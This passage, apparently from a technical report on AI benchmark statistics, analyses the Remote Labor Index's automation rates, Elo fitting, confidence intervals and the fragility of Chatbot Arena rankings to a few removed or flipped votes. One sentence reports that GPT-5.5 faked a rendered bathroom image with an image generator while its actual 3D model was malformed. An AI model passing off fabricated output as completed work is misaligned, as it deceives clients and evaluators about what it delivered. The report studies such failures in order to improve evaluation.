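3. It meets the conditions for verdict 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects with verdict 2 or 3. As in GDPval, the AI's deliverable competes with a human's, but here judges know which one is the freelancer's and use it to see what an acceptable result looks like. If the freelancer's deliverable has a small flaw, they are supposed to forgive the same flaw in the AI's. Verdict 2 also requires work that a client wouldn't send back, whereas an expert in GDPval can prefer one of two useless deliverables.

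The second measure is an Elo score. A judge sees two AI deliverables, with the freelancer's work shown as an example of a completed project. The judge answers two questions, which deliverable is closer to something a reasonable client would accept and which has the higher overall quality, and can declare a tie on either question.

Mazeika and colleagues merge the judge's two answers, one about completion and one about quality, into one preference. If at least one AI failed the project, only completion counts. If both succeeded, only quality counts. Suppose a client wants a 3D model of a ring and some pictures made from it. Agent A delivers a crude but usable model with dull pictures. Agent B delivers beautiful pictures from an image generator and no usable model. A judge might well say that A is closer to completion and B has the higher quality. No client would accept either, so only completion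 counts and A wins. The rule keeps attractive pictures from making up for missing work. This is a real danger, as shown by a floor-plan project that the Center for AI Safety later published, in which GPT-5.5 faked its picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator while its 3D model was malformed.

In October 2025 the quality question almost never counted. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects and the next best on five, so any two agents could have both succeeded on at most five. Nearly every preference behind the first Elo scores was a judgement about which of two failures was closer to acceptable.

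### Votes, agreement and audits

For each comparison between two AIs, two judges voted independently, and a third voted if they disagreed. If the three votes were one for each AI and one for neither, the result was a tie. Mazeika and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each AI and averaged each pair's results over all the projects on which it was compared. They drew projects and pairs at random but ensured that every pair was compared on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25. They then added the comparisons with the freelancer and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the full set, fixing the freelancer's score at 1,000.

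Judges agreed on 94.4% of the verdicts for the automation rate, which is about what chance would produce. If two judges each passed 3% of deliverables at random, they would agree 94% of the time, because both would nearly always say "fail". When almost everything fails, a high agreement rate can't show whether judges pick out the same successes.

The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every case in which a judge had passed an AI's work, so there should be few false successes. For the failures, two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen cases and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, up to 5.8% of the failures could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. For an agent with six successes and 234 failures, this would mean up to 14 missed successes and a true success rate of about 8% instead of 2.5%. Nothing suggests that the rate was that high, but the successes were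 checked much more strictly than the failures.

On comparisons between two AIs, judges agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random choices among three options. They directly opposed each other in only 5.9% of vote pairs, and in the remaining 37.2% one judge had a preference and the other had none. Under GDPval's formula, which gives half credit for such cases, agreement would be about 76%, slightly above the 71% for GDPval's experts. The figures of 94.4% and 56.9% therefore don't show that judges found it easier to compare an AI with a human than to compare two AIs.

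### The automation rate since October 2025

The first results were close to zero. Manus, an AI agent from the company Butterfly Effect, led with 2.5%, ahead of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% each.

By mid-2026, the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the same figures and ranks agents by automation rate, not Elo. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported rates of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

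Better models explain only part of this increase. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 per project. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours of running time. It also gave the models a desktop with over 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised each deliverable until the first had fixed it. The rate measures a model together with its tools and budget, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better models, better tools and bigger budgets. This combined rate is the right measure for a client who wants to know what AI can do now, but it is less suitable for working out how fast the models themselves are improving.

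### Do the two measures fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues say that the automation rate equals the probability that an agent will win or tie against the human under the standards of the Elo evaluation. If so, it should be possible to calculate an agent's automation rate, at least roughly, from its Elo score.

Converting an automation rate into an Elo score requires the number of ties, because the automation rate counts a tie as a full success and the Elo fit counts it as half. An agent that exactly matched the freelancer on every project would have an automation rate of 100% but an Elo score of 1,000, the same as if it had won half the time. Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% would correspond to an Elo score of about 939 if all its successes were wins, and about 766 if they were all ties.

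Ties make little difference at the low rates of 2025. The table below applies the standard Elo formula to the seven scores that Mazeika and colleagues published, truncated to whole points. GPT-5 appears twice because they tested it with two sets of tools. The implied rates are this report's own calculations.

| Agent | Elo score | Implied win rate against the freelancer | Observed wins and ties |
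|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5, command line | 436 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 431 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Average | | 4.1% | 1.6% |

Every implied rate is higher than the observed one, and the average is two and a half times as high. Counting ties at half value would widen the gap by lowering the observed rates to between 0.8% and 1.6% on average.

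A Bradley–Terry fit often misses individual pairs, as the example with A, B and R showed, so the row for Manus alone would prove nothing. But the fit has to make the freelancer's total expected wins equal the observed total, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges badly. If each agent faced the freelancer on all 240 projects, the agents had 27 successes in 1,680 comparisons, while the published scores predict about 69. An ordinary fit can't be that far off in total. This is true whether the fit weighted each pair by its number of projects or weighted all pairs equally, because the agents' comparisons with the freelancer would all have equal weight in both cases.

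The published scores must therefore reflect something besides a plain fit to these results. Mazeika and colleagues don't state what, so the two explanations here are guesses. The program may have penalized extreme scores, which would pull the agents in the right direction, towards the human. The penalty would have far more influence than in the three-competitor example if the program treated each pair's average as a single observation, because eight competitors make only 28 pairs. Alternatively, the fit may have used the judges' verdicts from before the audit, when there may have been more successes.

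The error, if it is one, makes the agents look better than they are. A 2.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score of 364, so the published 509 puts Manus about 145 points too close to the freelancer. The order of the agents may still be right, because most of the information about it comes from comparisons between agents, and these can separate two agents that both fail nearly every project. ChatGPT agent, for instance, is third by Elo score but fifth by automation rate. It had three successes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had five, a difference that could easily be luck.

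### What each role supports

When the reference is the opponent, an automation rate of 41.3% means that judges would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's on about two projects in five. This rate doesn't change when another model joins the leaderboard. However, it distinguishes models poorly when they all lose to the reference or all beat it, and telling two models apart generally takes more comparisons through a common opponent than directly against each other.

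When evaluators see the reference but don't rank it, the comparison can rank models that all fail, as it did in October 2025. Manus led the Elo ranking while failing 234 of 240 projects. Placing it on a scale that included a human required separate comparisons with the freelancer.

Getting the order right and getting the distance to the human right are different achievements, as the Center for AI Safety found when it tried to automate the judging. It built an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It then adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human judges' combined rate of 3.3%. On two newer models the judge was much too generous:

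| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Yet it ranked the models in almost the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires operating professional software, which AI agents are still bad at. For example, a judge won't notice that the picture is fake if it doesn't open the 3D file.

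This is the reason to distrust the 818-point gap between Fable 5 and the human on the June version of GDPval-AA, where the judges were also language models. The exaggeration may be smaller there because GDPval's tasks are easier to inspect than a 3D project, but the leaderboard's scores are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far a professional is behind. Human judges gave Fable 5 only 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index that same summer. Differences between the tasks explain much of this contrast, but human experts would have to grade Fable 5 on GDPval to show how much.

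### When models beat the reference

A human-written reference becomes less useful as models improve. On the Elo scale, a 99% win rate puts a model 798 points ahead of the reference, and 99.5% puts it 920 points ahead. At that level, changing one verdict in 200 moves the score by over 120 points, so a single careless judge or faulty task can decide which of two models leads. Near 50%, the same change moves it by about 3 points.

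Patwardhan and colleagues say they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models to keep the win rate from reaching its ceiling. GDPval-AA went further by comparing models with one another and using a model as the anchor. This restores precision among the top models, but the leaderboard no longer compares models with human work.

A calculation can preserve the connection. If one model beats the professional 74% of the time and a newer one beats that model 74% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the newer one would beat the professional 89% of the time, though no judge has compared the two. The prediction assumes that whatever makes experts prefer one model's work to another's would also make them prefer it to a human's. This could fail if, for example, the newer model had improved only its slides and the professional still had better figures. Each further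 replacement adds another such assumption, and putting the old human deliverables back into the comparison occasionally would test them.

Showing judges the reference has a different problem, which is that it helps them less once both AIs succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's work shows judges what a client would accept, which is what they need to decide which of two failures came closer. When both AIs succeed, judges decide on the quality question instead, and the freelancer's work no longer sets the relevant standard. If both deliverables are better than the freelancer's, similarity to it no longer counts in either one's favour. The benchmark has not reached this stage. Opus 5.5 succeeds on 21.3% of the projects, so it and Fable 5.2 can both have succeeded on at most that share, and judges comparing them would still decide nearly four projects out of five on the completion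 question.

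## How many comparisons does a ranking need?

The number of comparisons a ranking needs depends on how close the models are and which opponents they meet. If two models are 100 Elo points apart, about 100 direct comparisons will usually show which is better. The top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026 were 2 points apart, and it would take over 200,000 direct comparisons to separate them as reliably.

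### The error in a single score

Suppose a model meets one opponent $n$ times and wins each comparison with probability $p$. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of its win rate, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With the opponent's score at zero, the model's strength score is the log-odds $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A small change in $p$ changes $\theta$ by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much, so the standard error of the score is

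$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to Elo points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score.

If a model wins 50 of 100 comparisons, $n\,p(1-p)$ is 25, so the standard error is 0.2, or 35 Elo points, and the interval is ±68 points.

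Manus succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. If each success counts as a win, $n\,p(1-p)$ is 5.85. This gives a standard error of 0.41, or 72 points, and an interval of ±141 points around a score of 364. Manus had more than twice as many comparisons as the first model, but its score is only half as precise.

The win rates show the opposite pattern. Manus' win rate is accurate to within 2 percentage points, and the other model's only to within 10. The patterns differ because the Elo scale stretches small differences in win rate near 0% and 100%. An interval of ±50 Elo points takes about 185 comparisons at a win rate of 50%, 980 at 95% and 4,700 at 99%.

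With only six wins, even the ±141 is approximate. An exact calculation gives an interval that extends 176 points down and 138 points up.

Most models have several opponents, and each opponent adds $n\,p(1-p)$ to the total. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses one divided by this total as a quick estimate of the variance, which is the square of the standard error. In the worked example with two models and a professional, this gives ±51 points for A. The full calculation gives ±62. The quick estimate is smaller because it treats B's score as known exactly.

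### Comparing models directly or through the reference

Suppose A and B are equally strong and evaluators can afford $N$ comparisons. If they compare A and B directly, $p$ is one half and the variance of the gap between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{N \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12} = \frac{4}{N}.$$

In a star design, where each model meets only the reference, A and B get $N/2$ comparisons each. Let $p$ be the probability that either one beats the reference. The gap is now the difference between two separately estimated scores, and their variances add up:

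$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{star}} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\frac{N}{2}\,p(1-p)} = \frac{4}{N\,p(1-p)}.$$

Dividing the second variance by the first shows how many times more comparisons the star design needs for the same precision:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{star}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{direct}}} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the reference is as strong as the two models, ranking them through it takes 4 times as many comparisons as comparing them directly. Splitting the comparisons between two models doubles the number needed, and subtracting one noisy score from another doubles it again. If both models beat the reference 95% of the time, or both lose to it 95% of the time, ranking them takes 1/(0.95 × 0.05), or about 21, times as many.

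The penalty shrinks as the number of models grows, because direct comparisons then have to cover many pairs. A star design needs $m/(2(m-1)\,p(1-p))$ times as many comparisons as a balanced design for $m$ equal models. For 12 models, this factor is 2.2 if the reference is evenly matched with them and 11.5 if they beat it 95% of the time. A star design also makes it easier to add a model, since the new model only has to be compared with the reference.

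The table below shows how many direct comparisons it takes to detect a given gap between two models. The third column gives the number at which the half-width of the 95% interval equals the gap. With that many comparisons, there is only an even chance of detecting the gap, because the observed gap is as likely to be smaller than the true one as larger.

| Gap in Elo points | Stronger model's win rate | Comparisons for a 50% chance | Comparisons for an 80% chance |
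|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 390 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,640 | 9,480 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the median pair of AI agents was compared on 25 projects. For two evenly matched agents, 25 comparisons give an interval of ±136 points on the gap between them. Fitting all seven agents and the freelancer together reduces this to about ±70, or a little less because ties make the results less noisy. First-place Manus led last-place Gemini 2.5 Pro by 98 points and second-place Grok 4 by 41, so these comparisons can separate Manus from Gemini 2.5 Pro but not from Grok 4.

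### Bootstrap intervals

The standard error formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which they aren't in many evaluations. Evaluators often estimate the error by *bootstrapping* instead. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then refit the scores, and repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times. A model's interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its scores.

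GDPval's nine comparisons per task use the same professional's work, so their results tend to be correlated. Calculating the interval by drawing individual votes would treat all 1,980 of a model's comparisons as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

The size of the mistake depends on $\rho$, the correlation between two verdicts on the same task. Nine such verdicts carry as much information as $9/(1+8\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the interval for a model with a win rate near 50% would be ±28 points instead of ±15. If all nine verdicts on each task always agreed, the interval would be ±46 points.

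Drawing whole tasks, each with all its comparisons, solves this problem. It also suits benchmark users, who want to know whether the ranking would hold on other tasks of the same kind. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of how well models convert complex documents, draws whole pages. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) draws test documents. *CodeClash* (2025), in which language models compete at software engineering, draws entire tournaments. Its bootstrap errors closely matched those from the standard formula, so dependence within tournaments probably mattered little there.

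A bootstrap measures only the kinds of variation it reproduces. The bootstrap in *AmbiHTMLBench* keeps the models' outputs and the judges' verdicts fixed, so it leaves out how much the ranking would change if the models answered again or the judges voted again. *AmbiHTMLBench* therefore warns that a model that comes first in every resample is not certain to be the best.

### What overlapping intervals show

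In the worked example, A scored 845 ± 62 and B scored 769 ± 65. A's lead is 77 ± 59 points. That interval excludes zero, so the lead is probably not due to chance, even though the intervals for the two scores overlap by about 50 points.

Both scores are relative to the professional, R. If R was lucky in its comparisons, A and B both look too weak, but subtracting one score from the other removes this shared error. Treating the two errors as independent would give ±90 for the lead and wrongly suggest that the lead could easily be due to chance. To find out whether two models differ, evaluators should compute an interval for the gap between their scores, which is easy in a bootstrap because each refit contains both scores.

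The same caution applies to ranks based on intervals, such as the cautious rank on Chatbot Arena. Two models can share a rank even when the votes show that one is better.

Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence that two particular models differ, but a leaderboard of 12 models has 66 pairs. If all 12 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about three false differences. *AmbiHTMLBench* states that its intervals don't test all pairs at once.

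Even correcting for the number of pairs doesn't help if the Bradley–Terry model fits badly. *AnyRank* (2026) constructed a case in which bootstrapped Bradley–Terry rankings from 1,000 comparisons exceeded their nominal 5% error rate in five of six simulations. The fit consistently produced the same order, but it wasn't the order of the competitors' average performance, and resampling can't reveal an error that occurs in every resample.

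*AnyRank* uses sequential tests, which stay valid however often evaluators check the results. With ordinary 95% intervals, evaluators who check after every vote and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero will report far too many false differences.

### From 10 to 1,000 comparisons per pair

Levtsov and Ustalov simulated how quickly a ranking stabilizes, using nine models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They drew the same number of random comparisons for each pair of models, from 10 to 1,000 in steps of 10, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking. They repeated this 100 times at each step and measured the ranking's average difference from one based on 100,000 comparisons per pair.

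They settled on $12\,m\log m$ comparisons per pair for $m$ models, which gave stable results at a reasonable cost. With natural logarithms, this is about 237 per pair for nine models, or 8,500 in total. For 12 models it is 358 per pair, fewer than the 492 that Remeli and Hardt collected on MMLU Pro.

The rule is only a rough guide. Levtsov and Ustalov found the multiplier of 12 by trial and error, and they took $m\log m$ from work on the total number of comparisons a sorting method needs, not the number per pair. With 237 comparisons per pair, the interval for the gap between two of nine evenly matched models is about ±21 points. That is narrow enough to separate models that differ by 50 points but far too wide to separate those at the top of a modern leaderboard.

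In another of their simulations, with five text-generating models, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the average ranking when half the comparisons were ties. They note that this result depends on how close the models are and on the total number of comparisons.

A ranking can also be stable and wrong. In the toxicity data, XGBoost was the least accurate model but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. The model whose output was closer to the correct label, 0 or 1, won each comparison. XGBoost output only 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat every model with a less extreme output, such as 0.9 when the label was 1. More comparisons under this rule would have kept XGBoost in first place.

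In education, where examiners rank essays by pairwise comparison, the usual number is far lower. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets which found that about 10 comparisons per essay are generally enough. Ten comparisons against evenly matched opponents leave an interval of about ±215 points, which can work for essays because their quality varies so much. Reliability, usually measured as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, reaches 80% when the standard deviation of the true scores is twice the standard error. Here that is about 220 points, much wider than the spread among leading language models.

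### Choosing the next pair

Evaluators can make fewer comparisons by using earlier results to choose each pair. A comparison gives the most information when the two models are evenly matched, because the term $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%. If the stronger model wins 95% of the time, a comparison gives about a fifth as much information as one between evenly matched models.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for Chatbot Arena. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' version of it, the next vote goes to the pair with the largest value of

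$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{V}{N+1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons the pair already has and $V$ is the estimated variance of the gap between the two models. The value is high for pairs with noisy results or few comparisons, so the rule deliberately gives some pairs more votes than others.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested Arena's rule by adding 12 simulated comparisons to each of seven datasets to narrow one model's interval. Comparisons chosen at random narrowed it by less than 0.1%. Their own method, which estimates how each possible comparison would affect the interval, narrowed it by 0.17–0.72%. In most datasets, Arena's rule narrowed it slightly less than their method did. The percentages are small because nearly all the datasets already had thousands of comparisons.

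Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds whose true quality they knew. Judges in the simulation made random errors in 10–40% of comparisons. Webb and Picinali tried six ways of choosing pairs:

- Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing, and sometimes worse.
- A Bayesian method, which chooses the pairs it expects to be most informative, gave the most reliable scores.
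- Their own sorting method, which pairs sounds with similar Elo scores while spreading the comparisons evenly, gave the most accurate ranking.

When the judgements were very noisy, simple sorting could beat the Bayesian method. Webb and Picinali suggest that noise makes the Bayesian method worse at predicting which comparisons will be informative. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, the best method also depended on the noise. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome worked best at low and moderate noise, while choosing pairs by looking one comparison ahead worked best at the highest noise level.

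Random votes raise the number of comparisons a ranking needs. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) models a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin. For two closely matched models, the coin flips multiply the stronger one's margin above a 50% win rate by $q$, so detecting it takes $1/q^2$ times as many comparisons. If 30% of votes are coin flips, the number roughly doubles. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that replacing 30% of outcomes with random ones barely affected their rankings at moderate noise, presumably because they used more comparisons than the gaps between their items required.

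Adaptive methods also make the error harder to estimate. They choose each pair based on earlier results, so the comparisons are no longer independent. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that this can bias the scores, and cite an educational researcher, Tom Bramley, who found that adaptive selection makes rankings look more reliable than they are. Bootstrapping has a similar problem, because different early votes would have led the method to choose other pairs, but a bootstrap can only resample the votes already collected. Aczel and colleagues advise caution about their own bootstrap results for two datasets with adaptively chosen pairs.

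### When two votes decide first place

Standard errors describe the effect of chance on a ranking. Huang and colleagues instead studied the worst case by looking for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

They couldn't try every combination. One set of Chatbot Arena votes contains 57,477 votes, and the number of ways to choose just 57 of them has almost 200 digits. They therefore estimated the effect of each vote from the fitted model. Removing vote $n$ changes the scores by approximately

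$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

Here $x_n$ records which two models met, $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the predicted probability that it would win. The matrix $H$ measures how much information the data contain about each model, so a single vote matters less for a model with many votes. The term $y_n - p_n$ is the difference between the actual result and the prediction, so if a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times as much influence on the scores as a win.

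Huang and colleagues took the leader and a close rival, added up the effects of the votes that most supported the leader's advantage, removed those votes and refitted the scores exactly. If the order changes in the refit, then removing those votes is certain to reverse it. If it doesn't, a smaller or better-chosen set of votes may still reverse the order, because the search adds up the effects of single votes and can miss votes that matter only in combination.

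| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| MT-Bench, language model judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

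Removing the two Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 (1106-preview and 0125-preview). The paper is inconsistent about which was first. Its main text says in one place that 0125-preview lost the lead, and in another that 1106-preview was originally first but rose from second place. The appendix reproduces the two votes, and 0125-preview lost each to a much weaker model. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so 1106-preview must have been first originally and 0125-preview must have risen from second place.

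Both of GPT-4's losses look like mistakes. One visitor asked how to make Python code installable and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B that broke off mid-sentence. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list of general AI applications. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, says in MIT News' *Study* that the visitors may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

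MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, needed far more removals, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its questions and its expert judges. But it had only six models, and the gap between the top two may have been wider. The sports data support this second explanation, since the NBA ranking is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's even though basketball games aren't decided by votes.

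Huang and colleagues also think narrow gaps are a likely cause, and tested this on Chatbot Arena. Changing the leader took 38 removals instead of 2 after they deleted every comparison involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they deleted the models in second to fifth place. Further down the original ranking, where models are also close, removing a single vote was enough to swap the models in 10th and 11th place.

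### Dropping, adding and flipping votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and flipping votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed the leader by dropping 5 votes, flipping 3 or adding 9. Flipping takes fewer votes than dropping because each flip takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. On MT-Bench, changing the leader took 46 flips, compared with 92 drops, and adding votes did not change it within their limit of 5% of the data.

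They don't explain why they needed to drop 5 votes where Huang and colleagues needed only 2. The NBA figures also differ (24 games and 17), and NBA games can't end in ties, so the treatment of ties can't be the whole reason. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so the lower number is the better guide to how fragile a ranking is.

They also set a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole interval has to end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, 2removals were enough to swap the scores of the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and 19 were enough to meet the harder test. However, they chose the most vulnerable neighbouring pair in each ranking, so most neighbouring pairs would be harder to reverse.

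### Why a large sample doesn't help

Suppose A and B are compared only with each other, and A leads by 2 Elo points. A then wins 50.29% of the votes and B wins 49.71%. Removing votes for A equal to 0.58% of the total erases the lead.

| Votes | 95% interval for the 2-point lead | Removals that erase the lead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±6.8 points | 58 | 0.58% |
| 100,000 | ±2.2 points | 576 | 0.58% |
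| 1,000,000 | ±0.7 points | 5,756 | 0.58% |

With a million votes, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for A's lead, but the share of votes that must be removed to change the ranking is the same as before, because it depends only on the size of the lead. In their slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. If two models are compared only with each other, any lead below 3.5 points is questionable under this rule.

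Larger samples can make fragile results more common, because they let evaluators declare smaller leads significant. With $n$ votes, a lead that is barely significant at the 5% level is about $1.96\sqrt{n}$ more wins than losses, which is about 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. Huang and colleagues say in a conference abstract that the sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

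Sampling error measures how much a ranking would change if evaluators drew another random sample of the same kind. Removing the most influential votes shows whether the ranking depends on a tiny part of the existing sample, which matters when future use won't resemble a random draw from the same votes. A company whose employees ask slightly different questions than Arena's visitors do has no good reason to rely on a 2-point lead, even if a million votes support it.

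For Chatbot Arena's two leaders, however, ordinary sampling error was already enough to put the order in doubt. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random typically moves the gap between two models by only a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been smaller than that. Any reasonable interval would have shown the two models as tied, so the two votes only decided the order within a tie.

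More worryingly, even ranks that allow for uncertainty can depend on a few dozen votes. Using bootstrap intervals, Huang and colleagues needed to remove 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. This is partly because any cut-off creates borderline cases, and a few votes can push a model across it.

The overall order is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disrupt the whole ranking of 64 models as much as possible. The Kendall's distance between the original and new rankings, which is the share of model pairs whose order differs, was about 0.75%, or 15 of 2,016 pairs. They describe the leaderboard as non-robust by this measure too, but a ranking that keeps over 99% of its pairs in order under a targeted attack is stable enough for most purposes other than naming a winner.

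## What happens when some pairs are compared more often than others?

More votes make a ranking more precise, but drawing them from a different mix of pairs can change the ranking itself, even if nobody's preferences change. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly, such a change can only be due to chance. Otherwise, the scores depend partly on how often each pair was compared.

### One set of preferences, two rankings

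Suppose judges prefer model A to the reference R in 60% of comparisons, model B to R in 50%, and B to A in 60%. One team of evaluators compares each pair 100 times, which is a balanced design. A second team also compares each model with R 100 times, but compares A with B only 10 times. Suppose also that both teams' results match these rates exactly, so chance has no effect.

In the balanced design, B has 110 wins, A has 100 and R has 90. The Bradley–Terry order is then the order of total wins, so B comes first. With R's strength set to 1, A's expected wins equal its observed wins when

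$$\frac{s_A}{s_A+1}+\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}=1,$$

which requires $s_B=s_A^2$. B's condition then becomes

$$\frac{s_A^2}{s_A^2+1}+\frac{s_A}{s_A+1}=1.1.$$

The solution is $s_A=1.143$ and $s_B=1.307$. With R at 1,000 Elo points, A scores 1,023.3 and B scores 1,046.5, so B leads by about 23 points.

In the second team's data, A has 64 wins and B has 56, and the conditions are

$$\frac{100\,s_A}{s_A+1}+\frac{10\,s_A}{s_A+s_B}=64,\qquad \frac{100\,s_B}{s_B+1}+\frac{10\,s_B}{s_A+s_B}=56.$$

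Now $s_A=1.400$ and $s_B=1.069$. A scores 1,058.4 and B scores 1,011.6, so A leads by about 47. The two models tie when the second team makes 50 comparisons between them, and A leads whenever the team makes fewer.

With so few comparisons, real evaluators could get either order by chance. If both teams made 100 times as many, the scores would stay the same, but the 95% intervals for the gap would shrink to about ±6 and ±9 points, and each team would be confident of its own order.

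The fitted win rates show where the two fits differ:

| Pair | True rate | Fitted, balanced | Fitted, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats R | 60% | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| B beats R | 50% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| B beats A | 60% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

If $q_{ij}$ is the true rate at which $i$ beats $j$, a fit to plentiful data satisfies

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,(q_{ij}-p_{ij})=0$$

for every competitor $i$. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, one set of strengths makes every bracket zero, so the numbers $n_{ij}$ affect only the precision. When it is false, no strengths can do that, and the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. The numbers $n_{ij}$ are the weights in that trade. The second team gave the pair A and B a tenth of the weight of the other pairs, so the fit gets that pair badly wrong in order to match the results against R.

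The balanced ranking measures how well each model does against the average opponent, while the unbalanced one mostly measures how well it does against R. Either can be sensible to measure, but readers can't tell from the scores alone which one the evaluators chose.

The preferences in this example are inconsistent, because A beats R, R is level with B, and B beats A. Milder failures of the model have the same effect. If B beat R 52% of the time, the majority preference in every pair would fit the order B, A, R, but the model would still rank A first if A and B were compared fewer than 40 times.

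### Cycles of preference

Preferences are *non-transitive* when they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since A would have to score above itself.

Judges can produce a cycle even if they are consistent. Suppose the prompts are split equally among code, essays and translations, and judges rank the models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on essays and C > A > B on translations. When the votes are pooled, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three.

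Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often language model judges produce cycles on single prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which evaluators usually rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. For four triples of models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0–8.5%, and highest when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21–23% for every triple. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Both judges are old, and current ones may do better.

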